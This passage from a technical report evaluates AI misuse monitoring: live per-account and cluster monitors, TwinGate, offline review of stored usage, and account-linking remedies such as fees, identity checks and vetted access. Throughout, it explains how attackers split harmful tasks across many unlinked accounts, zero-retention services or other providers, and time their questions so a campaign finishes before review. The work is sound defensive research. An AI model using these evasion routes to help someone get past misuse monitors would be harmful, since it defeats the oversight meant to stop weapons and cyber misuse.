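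Pramod and colleagues ran a similar small test to check their data for a flaw. They kept the users' messages in 50 attacks and had Gemma 4 rewrite the agent's turns, this time without showing it the attacker's goal. A sequential monitor flagged 42 of the original attacks and 40 of the rewritten ones. In 34 of those 40, it first flagged a user's message. Changing the agent's turns may therefore have little effect on a monitor's flags, even if the monitor reads those turns.

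If a monitor reads only questions, this first run can change its flags only through random variation in its scores. Unchanged flags therefore don't show that the monitor copes well with the stand-in. Suppose it flags the cheat at her fifth question in both runs. Her first four answers from this year's assistant contain half of what she needs, but the first four from the stand-in contain all of it. Recall is the same in both runs, but the monitor catches her in time only in the run with this year's assistant.

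The organisers therefore need experts to mark the closure turn separately for each set of answers. The experts should not know which assistant wrote the answers or when the monitor flagged them, because they may otherwise unconsciously place the closure turn just after a flag.

Richer answers can bring the closure turn forward, but they may also make the cheat's purpose clearer to a monitor that reads answers, so its first flag may come earlier too. Suppose the closure turn moves from the eighth question to the fourth. A first flag that moves from the sixth question to the third is still in time, but one that moves only to the fifth is too late. The organisers should report these monitors separately from those that read only questions, because an average over both kinds could hide a gain for one and a loss for the other.

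In a second run, testers plan their own questions for each assistant, and any result for either kind of monitor can change.

| | Same questions, new answers | New questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads only questions | Flags stay the same, but the user may finish sooner | Flags and completion may both change |
| Monitor reads questions and answers | Flags and completion may both change | Flags and completion may both change |

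The test also needs new answers for honest customers. If the answers to the pastry cook become more detailed, a monitor that reads them may flag her more often. Suppose the monitor catches 70% of attacks with this year's assistant and 80% with the stand-in, while its false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% of honest conversations. It may be reacting to detailed answers in general rather than recognising attacks better. The organisers can use the saved scores to find the threshold that brings the false-positive rate back to 0.1%, then recalculate how many attacks the monitor catches. They should report this result separately because it describes an adjusted monitor, not the one they have.

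Refusals also need to stay the same in the first run, because some monitors treat a refusal as evidence against the user. In the copies of attacks where the agent refused, the monitor of intent gave the refusal an average score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 with nine of the ten models tested. Pramod and colleagues count a flag there as an error, since the agent does no harm. However, a refusal may be a useful clue for an account-level monitor, because a user whose attack fails may try again later. If the stand-in refuses less often than this year's assistant, the monitor gets fewer of these clues, and the organisers could mistakenly blame the added knowledge for the missed attacks.

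A monitor trained on one model's answers may not work as well on another's. Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate only on conversations with GPT-5.2, then used it to protect Gemini 3.1 Pro from an attacker that could change its plan after each answer or block. They report that it carried over to the new model. In their tests under unfamiliar conditions, it reduced attack success by up to 45%, depending on the category. This is encouraging, but switching between two companies' models mainly tests differences in style and behaviour, whereas a stand-in adds a deliberate difference in knowledge.

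The organisers should also check that the monitor is still working. Pramod and colleagues found that one model, when allowed to reason at length, used up its output limit before giving a score. Their software recorded the lowest score each time this happened, and AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.50. The number of distinct scores also fell from 303 to 10, a warning sign that is easy to check for. A stand-in's longer answers could cause a similar failure by pushing early questions out of the monitor's input. The results would then look the same as if a more knowledgeable assistant had defeated the monitor.

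For an account-level test, the organisers insert the cheat's questions at the same places in the same honest histories for both assistants, using both short and long histories. If the first classifier reads only questions, the same requests enter the store with either assistant. If it also reads answers, the stand-in's richer answers may make more of the cheat's questions enter the store, which would help the monitor.

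The organisers can then remove the questions that the cheat no longer needs to ask with the stand-in. If she needed eight answers from this year's assistant but needs only four from the stand-in, they replay her history with only those four questions. The second classifier then has half as many cake questions to connect. If it flags her with eight in the store but not with four, the stand-in's knowledge has weakened the monitor by shortening the attack, even if the monitor never reads the answers.

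## Testing monitoring when requests come from many accounts

If an attacker asks each question from a different account, a monitor that checks each account separately can't link the questions. For example, the monitor proposed in *Magnet* keeps a list for each user ID of the parts of a harmful project that the user has obtained, and flags the user once the list covers enough of the project. With one question per account, no list has more than one entry. The paper assumes that the attacker uses a single account, and leaves attackers who use several to future work.

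To catch her, the organisers have to find her few questions among everyone else's, then work out whether one person will combine the answers. Researchers have made real progress on the first step, but the second is much harder, and sometimes the requests don't contain the information it requires.

### Score, cluster and judge

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that compares accounts while users wait for their answers. Suppose the cousins use one of their accounts to ask how to stop cream from sinking. An ordinary monitor, a language model that checks only the current conversation, might give this request a suspicion score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

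The system then turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares this embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster, a group of similar conversations from any account. The conversation joins the closest cluster, perhaps one about cream and glaze, or starts a new one if none is close enough. For each cluster, the system keeps the most suspicious conversations, ranked by score and without duplicates.

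Most requests go no further, but a second language model judges a few of them. It reads the current request alongside the most suspicious earlier conversations in the cluster, then allows or refuses the request. The system calls this judge if the request's own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal. It also calls the judge if the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set total and enough earlier conversations each score above a separate threshold. Suppose the cluster needs four earlier conversations above 0.25 and a total above 1. If the cousins' questions all score 0.3, the fifth one triggers a review, although none would have alone.

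The judge's instructions tell it to give more weight to a pattern across several sessions than to repetition within one.

Comparing a request with a few cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with every stored conversation. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor. Most of the delay is in the small share of requests that go to the judge.

### What the clusters added

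For the test, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an automated attacker that tackled hard computer-security puzzles. A weak model, gpt-oss-120b, managed the work and gave pieces of it to GPT-5.2 helpers, which each started a fresh conversation and didn't know the goal. The weak model solved none of the puzzles alone and 37% with ten helpers. The ordinary monitor caught this attacker about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack on agents. With twenty helpers, the attacker solved only 20% of the puzzles. Spreading a task more thinly may therefore make an attacker less successful, although ten puzzles are too few to be sure.

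The researchers hid these attacks in benign traffic, most of it from programming agents, and varied how much of it there was.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Best ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |

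With the larger benign background, the clusters helped the monitor catch about 11 more campaigns in every 100 at the same false-positive rate, but a third of the campaigns still got through without any refusals. One of the test streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, so a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean refusing about 400 benign conversations. Attackers are probably much rarer than that in a provider's real traffic, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the clusters' advantage narrows as the benign background grows very large.

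With the clusters, the monitor also detected campaigns earlier. At a looser setting, again with 100 benign conversations per harmful one, it caught 85.0% of campaigns and refused 4.30% of benign conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. In the slowest detections, the attacker took 25.4 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37.2 for a setting of the ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. An agent may take dozens of small steps to do one thing, so these figures don't translate directly into a number of questions about cake, but 25 steps could still be most of an attack.

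Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then spent two months attacking successive versions of it, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that fragments of one campaign could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in clusters too long and caused false alarms. The final version therefore considers several nearby clusters and shows the judge only the strongest evidence. It also caught people who tried variants of the same ordinary trick from different accounts, though the researchers hadn't designed it for that.

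The researchers say the monitor does not solve the problem. It works when fragments leave enough similar evidence to form a cluster, and an attacker who disguises the fragments well can still complete part of the task. The benign traffic came from general programming and web-browsing work, and the researchers did not select users who needed the same help as the attacker. The test therefore measures the false-positive rate only for ordinary customers, not for honest users who need that help.

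### Searching by purpose

An ordinary embedding groups texts by topic, so it can miss the connection when the cheat asks about marzipan on one account and oven temperatures on another. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder (a model that produces embeddings) to place fragments of the same harmful task close together, whatever their topics. The training also pushed benign requests away from these fragments, but it did not pull benign requests together, because that could have created tight groups that looked like attacks.

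TwinGate uses no account information. When a request arrives, the system uses an unmodified encoder to check whether it is nearly identical to an earlier request, and if so, repeats its decision on that request. Otherwise, the system blocks the new request if a trained encoder places it close enough to any earlier one.

The first fragment of an attack usually gets through because there is nothing to match it with. On average, the first block came at position 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers. When TwinGate required three earlier matches instead of one, recall fell from 77% to 51% and the average first block moved to position 4.11. The answers given before the first block matter more if the assistant is capable enough to make each one more complete.

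In the main test, TwinGate had a recall above 0.76 with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. None of the harmful tasks were in its training data. The test also included benign tasks that the same models had split up, so TwinGate could not succeed just by recognising the style of a split request. An automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, 9% of the time against TwinGate, and at most 18% of the time when the attacker had a copy of TwinGate.

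Recall here means the share of attacks in which TwinGate blocked at least one fragment. The false-positive rate is per request, and it can't be compared directly with the 1.47% of conversations in the clustering test because one conversation can contain many requests.

TwinGate is fast enough for a busy service, handling more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, but memory is a tighter limit. One processor could store about 6 million earlier requests, which a service receiving 1,000 a second would reach in 100 minutes, while the cheat may take two weeks. TwinGate can merge similar old requests to save space, and it still performed well with room for only a quarter of the traffic. But at 1,000 requests a second, two weeks of traffic is about 1.2 billion requests, and a quarter of that would fill about 50 such processors for each of TwinGate's two databases. A large provider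 could afford the hardware, but it would also be keeping a searchable record of much of what its customers had asked.

Liao and colleagues tested a similar search in which a language model judges each request together with the earlier requests the search finds. A model with 8 billion parameters recognised 52% of the harmful fragments when given one earlier request and 74% when given five. The second result is close to the 77% it recognised when the researchers gave it five fragments they knew came from the same task.

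They then hid about 2,000 fragments of harmful and benign tasks among 50,000 real chat requests. The top search result for a fragment came from the same task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 91.0% when they added all the fragments of 24 other tasks, and to 77.2% when they instead added five look-alikes for each fragment, with a similar meaning but a different purpose. The look-alikes lowered the match rate far more than the volume of traffic did. Results were worst for harmful fragments. With both the other tasks and the look-alikes added, five encoders found a match from the right task for only 51% to 62% of them.

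### TwinGate among honest look-alikes

TwinGate's original test drew its benign traffic from general collections of instructions and chats, and its attacks from general collections of harmful requests, so an honest user in that test would rarely have wanted exactly the same help as an attacker. Sun, Zhao and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on TwinGate, tested an adapted version with thousands of matched benign requests (ordinary users' requests for the same help as attackers). They allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of these and 0.5% of unrelated requests. At the setting that met both limits, TwinGate blocked nothing, including the attacks. Other settings met the limit for matched requests but blocked between 43% and 63% of unrelated ones.

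The adaptation caused some of this. It used only the first 64 tokens of each request, less than 5% of a typical one, and about half of those tokens were standard text shared by nearly all the matched requests. After the researchers repaired it, it could tell requests for the relevant help from unrelated requests moderately well (AUC 0.78), but it was no better than guessing at telling the attacker's fragments from matched benign requests (AUC 0.496).

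The repaired version also blocked nothing within the limits. Nearly every request had an almost identical predecessor, with a similarity of 0.999 or more, so no threshold could separate them. The test probably contributed to this, because the researchers had generated many versions of each request. A provider's traffic may contain fewer near copies, so the complete failure to block attacks is a poor predictor of how TwinGate would do in service, and the AUC of 0.496 is more informative.

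Much of the difference between the two results comes from the use of matched requests. In TwinGate's own test, the content of a request was often enough to mark it as part of an attack, but this was no longer true when the requests were matched.

The organisers could still tell the cheat from an honest baker if they knew which accounts belonged together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues let the attacker use accounts that the provider could not link. Five questions from five accounts then look the same whether one person combines the answers or five people each bake their own cake. The researchers prove that the provider cannot distinguish these cases by any calculation from the requests alone. The assistant's answers don't help, because they would be the same in both cases. A judge that treats a pattern across several accounts as strong evidence may be especially likely to flag honest bakers wrongly,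 because they can produce such a pattern in a busy week without any cheat involved.

Three reference monitors show how much detection depends on information about who will combine the answers. The first had this information and stopped every attack without blocking an honest request. The second was given exactly what help each request sought and kept a separate tally for each account. It stopped none of the attacks because each fragment came from a new account. A version of the second monitor with one tally for all accounts stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the matched benign requests.

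None of the eight realistic monitors came close to being usable. In the main test, the best one that stayed within both limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. In another test, on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers tried nearly 1,400 threshold settings across several monitors. At the median setting, a monitor blocked the attacker's fragments only 1.03 times as often as matched benign requests.

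They also adapted the cluster monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had built, and their version also blocked nothing. This is weak evidence against the original, because the adapted judge had only 2 billion parameters and was given at most 400 characters of each request, whereas the original used GPT-4.1 mini.

### The lowest possible price

Sun, Zhao and colleagues also calculated how well the best possible monitor could do if attack and benign requests look alike and the provider can't link the accounts. Suppose the cake requires one answer each about sponge, cream and glaze. Ten honest entrants ask the same question as the cheat about sponge, four ask the one about cream and seven ask the one about glaze. The cheat fails if she misses any of the answers, so blocking every question about cream is sure to stop her and leaves the fewest honest entrants, four, without an answer.

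Blocking fewer questions doesn't change the ratio of four honest requests blocked for each time the monitor stops the cheat. If it blocks one of the five cream questions at random, it stops the cheat one time in five and blocks an honest baker the other four times. If it blocks all five, it always stops her but also blocks four honest requests.

For a set of tasks, let D be the number of matched benign requests for each task's least requested fragment, added up over all the tasks. Let B be the number of matched benign requests that the monitor blocks, on average, in one campaign. Then

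minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

This is the attacker's success rate on the task the monitor protects least well. The formula assumes that the attacker gets one try at each fragment and that no two tasks share a fragment. In the example D is 4, so a monitor that blocks two honest requests on average can't reduce the cheat's success rate below 50%. The monitor can keep the rate to 50% by tossing a coin before the contest and blocking all the cream questions if it lands heads. With several tasks, the same toss decides for all of them.

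The researchers worked through a case with 91 tasks, 365 fragments (which they call operations) and one matched benign request for each fragment. Each task contributes 1 to D, so D is 91. Full protection requires B to be 91 too, which means the provider would have to block 91 of the 365 matched requests, or 24.93%. If the provider will block only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and at least 96% of attacks succeed.

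The real collection had 11,393 matched requests, spread unevenly over the fragments. D was 1,998, so full protection would block 17.54% of matched requests, and limiting blocks to 1% would leave attack success at 94% or more. Adding honest traffic does not change these percentages if requests for every fragment grow in proportion, because B and D then grow together. If tasks share fragments, one block can protect several tasks. In a variation where 80% of the fragments were shared, the share of matched requests blocked under full protection fell to 13.4%.

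A live monitor usually has to block more than this minimum, since it must decide on each request before later ones arrive. On one set of 2,167 matched requests, the monitor with one tally for all accounts blocked 22.4%, while blocking 17.1% would have been enough with perfect hindsight.

Whether a provider can accept blocking this many legitimate requests depends on what it is protecting. The percentages are shares of matched requests, which may be a tiny part of all traffic. In one test, matched requests made up 0.061% of benign requests, so a monitor that blocked a quarter of them would have blocked only about 0.016% of benign requests overall. Sun, Zhao and colleagues warn that counting refusals as a share of all benign requests can understate the harm to legitimate users, because the refusals all fall on people with the same need. This is a good reason to report both figures. But their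 1% limit is a choice, and a provider worried about a weapon that could kill many people might reasonably accept a much higher one.

Nobody has shown what the tradeoff would be for weapons questions. Sun, Zhao and colleagues used invented programming tasks, and the cluster monitor was tested on security puzzles. A weapons project may depend on practical skill that no answer supplies, and it may produce a few short questions instead of long agent logs.

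For weapons, blocking misuse could mean refusing fewer or more honest requests. If every route to a weapon requires an answer that hardly any honest user wants, D is small and the provider can block that request with little effect on honest users. If students ask for every piece each week, D is large. A developer can get a first estimate of D by counting how many honest requests in its own traffic match each fragment.

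### When honest users are easy to recognise

False alarms fall sharply if the provider can recognise the honest users. Suppose most of the honest questions about cream come from a cookery school that has used the same account for years. The monitor can learn to allow the school's questions and block questions about cream from unfamiliar accounts. The school can then ask a hundred more questions without a false alarm.

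Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested an arrangement like this, in which the matched requests for each fragment all came from one stable group and the attacker used new accounts. Stopping every attack required blocking about 0.80% of matched requests, compared with 17.54% when every honest user also used a new account. The two cases used the same questions and differed only in the pattern of accounts.

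They also assigned the honest requests to groups at random in 800 different ways, and had a monitor use how new an account was as its evidence. With a limit of 1% on blocked matched requests, the median attack success was 80%, and in nine out of ten arrangements it fell between 36% and 91%. To predict its own result, a provider would need to know how its honest users are grouped, which public data doesn't show. If attackers can retry after a block and learn from what gets through, even the ideal monitor eventually loses this advantage at any fixed low rate of false blocks.

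### Running the test with a stand-in

The organisers can replay the cheat's campaign with this year's assistant and with the stand-in under different assumptions about how many accounts the provider can link. They might assume it can link all of them in one run, half in another, and none in a third. Sun, Zhao and colleagues recommend that any such report state the unit over which the monitor adds up evidence, what ties a request to that unit, and whether new accounts change the result.

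A cluster monitor can miss a shorter campaign too. With the thresholds in the earlier example, the fifth similar question triggers a review, so a cheat who needs only four answers from the stand-in finishes before the review, unless honest bakers have already added questions to the cluster.

The formula for the fewest honest requests that must be lost to stop the cheat suggests that a more knowledgeable assistant can raise that minimum. Suppose the stand-in's answer about glaze also covers the cream, so the cheat no longer asks about cream. She still asks about sponge, as do ten honest bakers, and about glaze, as do seven. Stopping her now means losing at least seven honest requests instead of four, even though the remaining questions are as suspicious as before. Dropping a more common question instead would leave the minimum at four.

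The number of honest requests that match hers can also fall. If the assistant can handle broader questions, she may ask one that combines sponge, cream and glaze, and perhaps only one honest baker in the contest would want all of that at once. The organisers should count the matched requests again for each new set of fragments.

### Identity checks, fees and vetted access

A better reading of the requests can't always reveal who will combine the answers, so the provider has to get that information elsewhere or limit what unknown users can obtain. Sun, Zhao and colleagues list options including payment, reputation, reliable links between accounts, limits on use and narrower permissions. They note that all of these restrict access to some degree and that attackers will look for ways around them.

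Identity checks stop a user from opening ten accounts in their own name. The provider can then judge all of that user's requests together, which is the easier problem of account-level monitoring. But identity checks don't reveal when other people, such as the user's relatives, make the requests and pass on the answers, because each account has a genuine and different owner.

Identity checks would greatly reduce privacy, because the provider would hold a record linking people's legal names to their questions about their health, marriages and work. A thief could do a lot of harm with that record. People without identity documents would lose access, as would some who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A credential that proves someone has only one account without revealing their name would avoid some of these problems, though some organisation would still have to check identities before issuing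 it.

Charging for each new account works best against attackers with little money. If the cheat has £200, she can open at most ten accounts at £20 each, or two at £100 each. At £20 each, the more than 3,500 accounts used in the model-copying campaign would have cost at least £70,000. A well-funded group could pay that, while a student with an honest question about glaze might not have £20 to spare. The organisers could refund the fee after a few months of ordinary use, but this would help attackers who prepare early as well as honest customers. A waiting period is also weak against early preparation. A one-week wait would use up half the time of a cheat who has two weeks, but would hardly affect one who opened her accounts last year.

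Vetted access is more selective. Anyone could still use the assistant, but detailed answers on a few sensitive subjects would go only to people who had shown a legitimate need. The cookery school would apply once and then ask freely. Vetting lets the provider recognise honest users with a matched need as a group, and protection had few drawbacks when the provider could do that.

This is probably the most promising remedy for weapons-related questions if the restricted subjects can stay narrow, since most customers would never need to apply. It would mainly burden people who have a real need but no institution to vouch for them, such as an independent researcher or a baker who works from home. Staff would also have to check the applications, and a vetted user could still pass answers on to someone else.

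Even a company that links requests well can only link those made to its own service. Liao and colleagues point out that a user's identity may be fragmented across providers, accounts and anonymous sessions, and that storing and searching histories raises questions of consent, retention and access whether or not it catches anyone. If the cheat puts half her questions to another contest's assistant, neither set of organisers has the whole pattern. They could share suspicious requests, but that would give a customer's questions to a company the customer had never dealt with.

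A developer can test these remedies with the same attackers it used to test the monitor. The attackers get the £200, pay the real price of every account, and wait for approval as real applicants would. The developer also puts a sample of honest users through the same checks and counts how many are turned away or give up before they get an answer.

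## Testing offline review of stored usage

If the live monitor misses the cheat, the organisers may still have a record of everything she asked. Searching that record may let them withhold the answers she still needs, or warn the judges before she enters the cake.

Discovering misuse late can prevent more harm if the user still has a lot of work to do after the model's last answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found several propaganda operations before they had built an audience. But a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had got further by the time Anthropic banned its accounts. The group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that didn't depend on Claude.

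Offline review has several advantages over a live monitor. It can use months of history and slower, more expensive models. Investigators can compare accounts and follow up tips from outsiders. They can also use later events. If a copied cake appeared at another contest, for example, the organisers would know which old questions to look for.

### From stored records to a closed account

How long the provider keeps its records (its retention period) limits how far back a search can go. If the organisers delete everything after 30 days and the cheat asks one question a week, they never have more than five of her eight questions at once. They also need to keep the answers and the account details that might link her to her cousins.

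Nobody can read all the stored usage, so the provider needs a way to condense it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by the task the user wanted done. The system embeds the summaries and groups similar ones into clusters. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

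On 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so ten million would cost about $4,900 at the same rate. A more careful model at five cents per conversation would cost $500,000. A provider can therefore run a cheap search over everything and use the expensive model only on the most suspicious accounts.

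Finding the cheat is much harder than sorting chats into broad categories. Clio would probably put her questions about sponge, cream and glaze in three separate clusters, each full of questions from honest bakers. It is better at finding many accounts that do the same thing. In one case, it revealed a large cluster of requests from different accounts for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. To find split requests, a provider could summarise each account's whole history, or group requests by purpose, as TwinGate does.

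The provider must then decide which cases people should read first. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and found a correlation of 0.71 between each cluster's average score and how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The disagreements helped find faults in the classifiers, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Comparing two automated measures won't reveal attacks that both miss.

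At Anthropic, a few authorised staff read the conversations behind a suspicious cluster, and the company did not automatically ban accounts based on clusters alone. Reviewers also need a standard of evidence for linking accounts. In a 2026 case report, OpenAI described a social media account in one influence operation that had posted the same images as accounts in another, but judged this insufficient to establish a connection. Reviewers with a looser standard would catch more cheats but also ban more honest bakers who happened to ask similar questions.

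A ban is not always the right response. Anthropic describes a month-long hacking campaign that ran entirely on access keys stolen from customers. Cancelling the stolen keys would stop the attacker without punishing the victims by closing their accounts.

### How investigators have found networks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the investigation of attacks on about thirty organisations, in which the work was split across Claude Code requests. The company attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which broke into a handful of its targets. The group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them and notified affected organisations. They analysed the pace, volume and pattern of requests,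 and used Claude to help with the large amount of data.

The ten days cover only the time after detection. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the total delay is unknown. The attackers were also unusually conspicuous, making thousands of requests at peak times, several per second.

The cases in Anthropic's 2026 report began with several kinds of lead.

| Case | First lead | What investigators found |
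|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI about a returning offender | One person mass-producing posts that looked spontaneous |
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside researchers | An account supporting a state-aligned operation |
| Fake local news sites | Continuing investigation of the region | About 70 sites with shared hosting, run from one account |
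| Grant application for risky virus research | Block by a live classifier | A platform serving dozens of life scientists |

The last case shows that live monitoring and later review can work together. A live monitor that blocks only one of the cheat's questions barely slows her, but the block gives investigators an account to start from.

A long history may also contain evidence in requests unrelated to the harmful task, though a careful attacker would make fewer such mistakes. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators of fake social media accounts who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed details of how they concealed the operation. Users in three Iranian propaganda operations repeatedly named their own institutions and roles in conversation with Claude.

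Anthropic also found split requests in real use. An Iranian developer of spying software worked through 16 organisations, each with a single operator. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work into smaller sessions. Anthropic eventually linked the activity, which is good evidence that review can find such campaigns.

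Investigators can also start with a known group of users. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This approach makes the search much smaller but misses anyone whose connection to the group is unknown.

### Planting campaigns in a copy of the traffic

To measure how often review catches misuse campaigns, a developer can plant synthetic ones in a secured copy of its traffic that is updated daily. Testers write the attackers' questions, the current model answers them, and the developer inserts these exchanges among real conversations. The planted accounts also need ordinary requests and plausible sign-up dates, payment records and working hours. Someone outside the review team can try to pick out the planted accounts without reading the suspicious questions. If that person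 succeeds, the reviewers might also recognise the accounts as fake.

Reviewers should know that test cases may appear during the year, but not when or how many. The cases go into their normal queue, and some weeks have none. If a reviewer bans a planted account, the software records the decision and treats it as real for the rest of the test. On any given day, the search can use only the records the provider would have had by then. Otherwise, it could flag the cheat's first question using her eighth, which she would not yet have asked.

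Suppose the developer plants 40 campaigns and follows them through the review.

| Stage | Campaigns remaining |
|---|---|
| Planted | 40 |
| Stored records contain enough evidence | 36 |
| Summaries keep the important details | 31 |
| The search brings the fragments together | 20 |
| The case ranks high enough for someone to read it | 15 |
| Reviewers recognise the attack | 12 |
| The provider acts before the attacker has every needed answer | 7 |

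Recall is 12 out of 40, or 30%, and detection before completion is 17.5%. The largest loss occurs in the search meant to bring the fragments together, so better reviewer training would help only a little. Even if reviewers recognised every attack they read, they would find only 15 of the 40. With 40 campaigns, the true recall could easily be from about 18% to 45%, so a developer would need more campaigns to detect a modest difference between two review systems.

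The developer should count all the hours reviewers spend, including those on false leads. If reviewers work for 240 hours and find 12 planted campaigns, they spend an average of 20 hours per campaign found. Reviewers may also flag real attackers in the copied traffic. A separate panel should judge these cases so that the test doesn't count a real discovery as a false alarm. If the panel confirms an attacker, the provider needs to act on the real account.

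Time to action runs from the attacker's first relevant question to the moment the provider cuts off access or withholds the next answer. The developer should record separately how long the case waited for enough evidence, for the next search, for a reviewer and for a decision, because hiring reviewers shortens only some of these waits.

To measure what the attacker had obtained by then, the developer can give the answers received to the same combining model it used to measure uplift and see how much of the task the model completes. Counting answers is less informative, because the first three might contain nearly everything the cheat needs.

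Many real investigations begin with tips, so the developer can also test how well reviewers follow them. For a random half of the campaigns, reviewers receive the name of one attacking account on a set day, and the developer counts how many of the attacker's other accounts they find. It should report these results separately, because a team that follows tips very well may still rarely find anything without one.

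The test also needs to continue after a ban. When Anthropic shut down the platform serving life scientists in May 2026, its operator regained access within days, so testers should return with new accounts after a realistic delay. If the cheat still needs five answers, the reviewers have several more chances to recognise her, but if she needs only one, the ban may delay her by only a few days.

### The same review with a stronger assistant

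Suppose the cheat asks one question every two days, starting on day 0, and the organisers' search can identify her once she has asked three. She asks the third on day 4. The search runs once a week and a reviewer takes three days to act, so the organisers ban her between day 7 and day 14.

With this year's assistant, she needs eight answers and would ask for the last on day 14, so the ban comes in time. With the stand-in, she needs only four and has the last on day 6, so even the earliest ban comes a day late. The review finds her in both runs, so recall doesn't change, but detection before completion falls from 100% to zero.

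To stop her with the stand-in, the organisers could search every day and have a reviewer act within a day. They would then ban her between day 5 and day 6, after she had the first three answers but before she got the fourth. If she asked all four questions in an afternoon, even this faster review would be too late, and the organisers would have to rely on live blocking or stopping her after she had the recipe.

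Real cases suggest how large the difference in speed could be. Anthropic describes one researcher who planned risky influenza experiments with the company's weaker models over several weeks and thousands of messages. Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on a different family of viruses. The tasks were too different to show that the stronger model caused the whole difference, and Anthropic does not claim that either researcher intended harm. But the second case shows that a user can finish a substantial piece of work before even a daily review begins.

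A shorter campaign can also be easier to recognise in review because the store may hold all of it at once, although the organisers have less time to prevent the harm. With 30-day retention and one question a week, they can see at most five of the eight questions she needs to ask this year's assistant. If she needs only four with the stand-in, all four are still in the store when she finishes.

The stand-in's longer answers may take reviewers longer to read. If a case takes 30 minutes instead of 20, a team with 100 hours a week can read 200 cases instead of 300. So the developer should repeat the test with the same reviewer hours, not the same number of cases. It should also use different reviewers or different campaigns for each model, because a reviewer who has already caught a cheat may remember her questions.

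### Missing records and private conversations

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep the text of their requests and answers. Clio's safety searches excluded certain trusted organisations with these contracts. The platform serving life scientists used a zero-retention service that hid its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through such services after the ban.

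A developer should count campaigns without stored text as missed, not exclude them from the results. Suppose review finds 90% of campaigns with stored text, but 20% of all campaigns use zero-retention services. If review finds none of that 20%, overall recall is 72%. If every attacker moves to those services, recall falls to zero. The test should also include campaigns that leave only some of their questions in the store, because two missing questions may be enough to hide the connection between the others.

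If the contract allows it, a provider could keep a live monitor's scores without the text, but a reviewer would struggle to judge a user from the scores alone. Anthropic argues that access to sensitive biological help will require some data retention and evidence of who the user is. Limiting these requirements to a few dangerous subjects would leave most zero-retention customers unaffected.

Records can also be missing because the attacker used another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve different models at different stages. A test can simulate this by removing some of the attacker's questions from the store while still letting her use the answers.

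Privacy protections can remove the evidence too. In ordinary use, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose descriptions contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can be extracted from such summaries, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep. If the cheat's eight questions formed their own cluster, Clio would discard it under that threshold. If they joined a large cluster about cakes, the description probably wouldn't mention her.

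For safety investigations, Anthropic turned off the size limit and the final privacy check and linked results to individual accounts, which makes an attacker easier to find but exposes more about everyone else. It restricted access to a small number of staff. A developer can run the planted campaigns with and without the privacy protections to measure how much the protections reduce recall. If the reduction is small, the developer has little reason to give investigators the more revealing version.

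The test copy contains private conversations, so it needs the same restrictions as the original records and a deletion date that the developer sets before the test begins.

### The attackers nobody caught

Published cases leave out the attackers who escaped notice. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but calculating recall would also require an estimate of the total number of attackers.

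The missing cases can also mislead the organisers about what attackers are like. Suppose 20 of 100 cheats are careless and review catches 18 of them, while the other 80 are careful and review catches four. Of the 22 caught, 82% are careless. The organisers might conclude that most cheats are careless and that their review works well, although most are careful and the review misses 78 of the 100.

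Average detection times can mislead if they include only caught attackers. A review that finds two campaigns in a day and misses 38 would seem faster than one that finds 30 in a week. The developer should report the share of all planted campaigns stopped by each day, so that missed campaigns stay in the calculation.

Outside tips can provide a rough check of a search's recall on real traffic. If tips identify 20 cheats, and the organisers' own search had already found eight of them, the estimated recall is about 40%. The true figure is probably lower, because a careless cheat is more likely both to attract a tip and to appear in the search.

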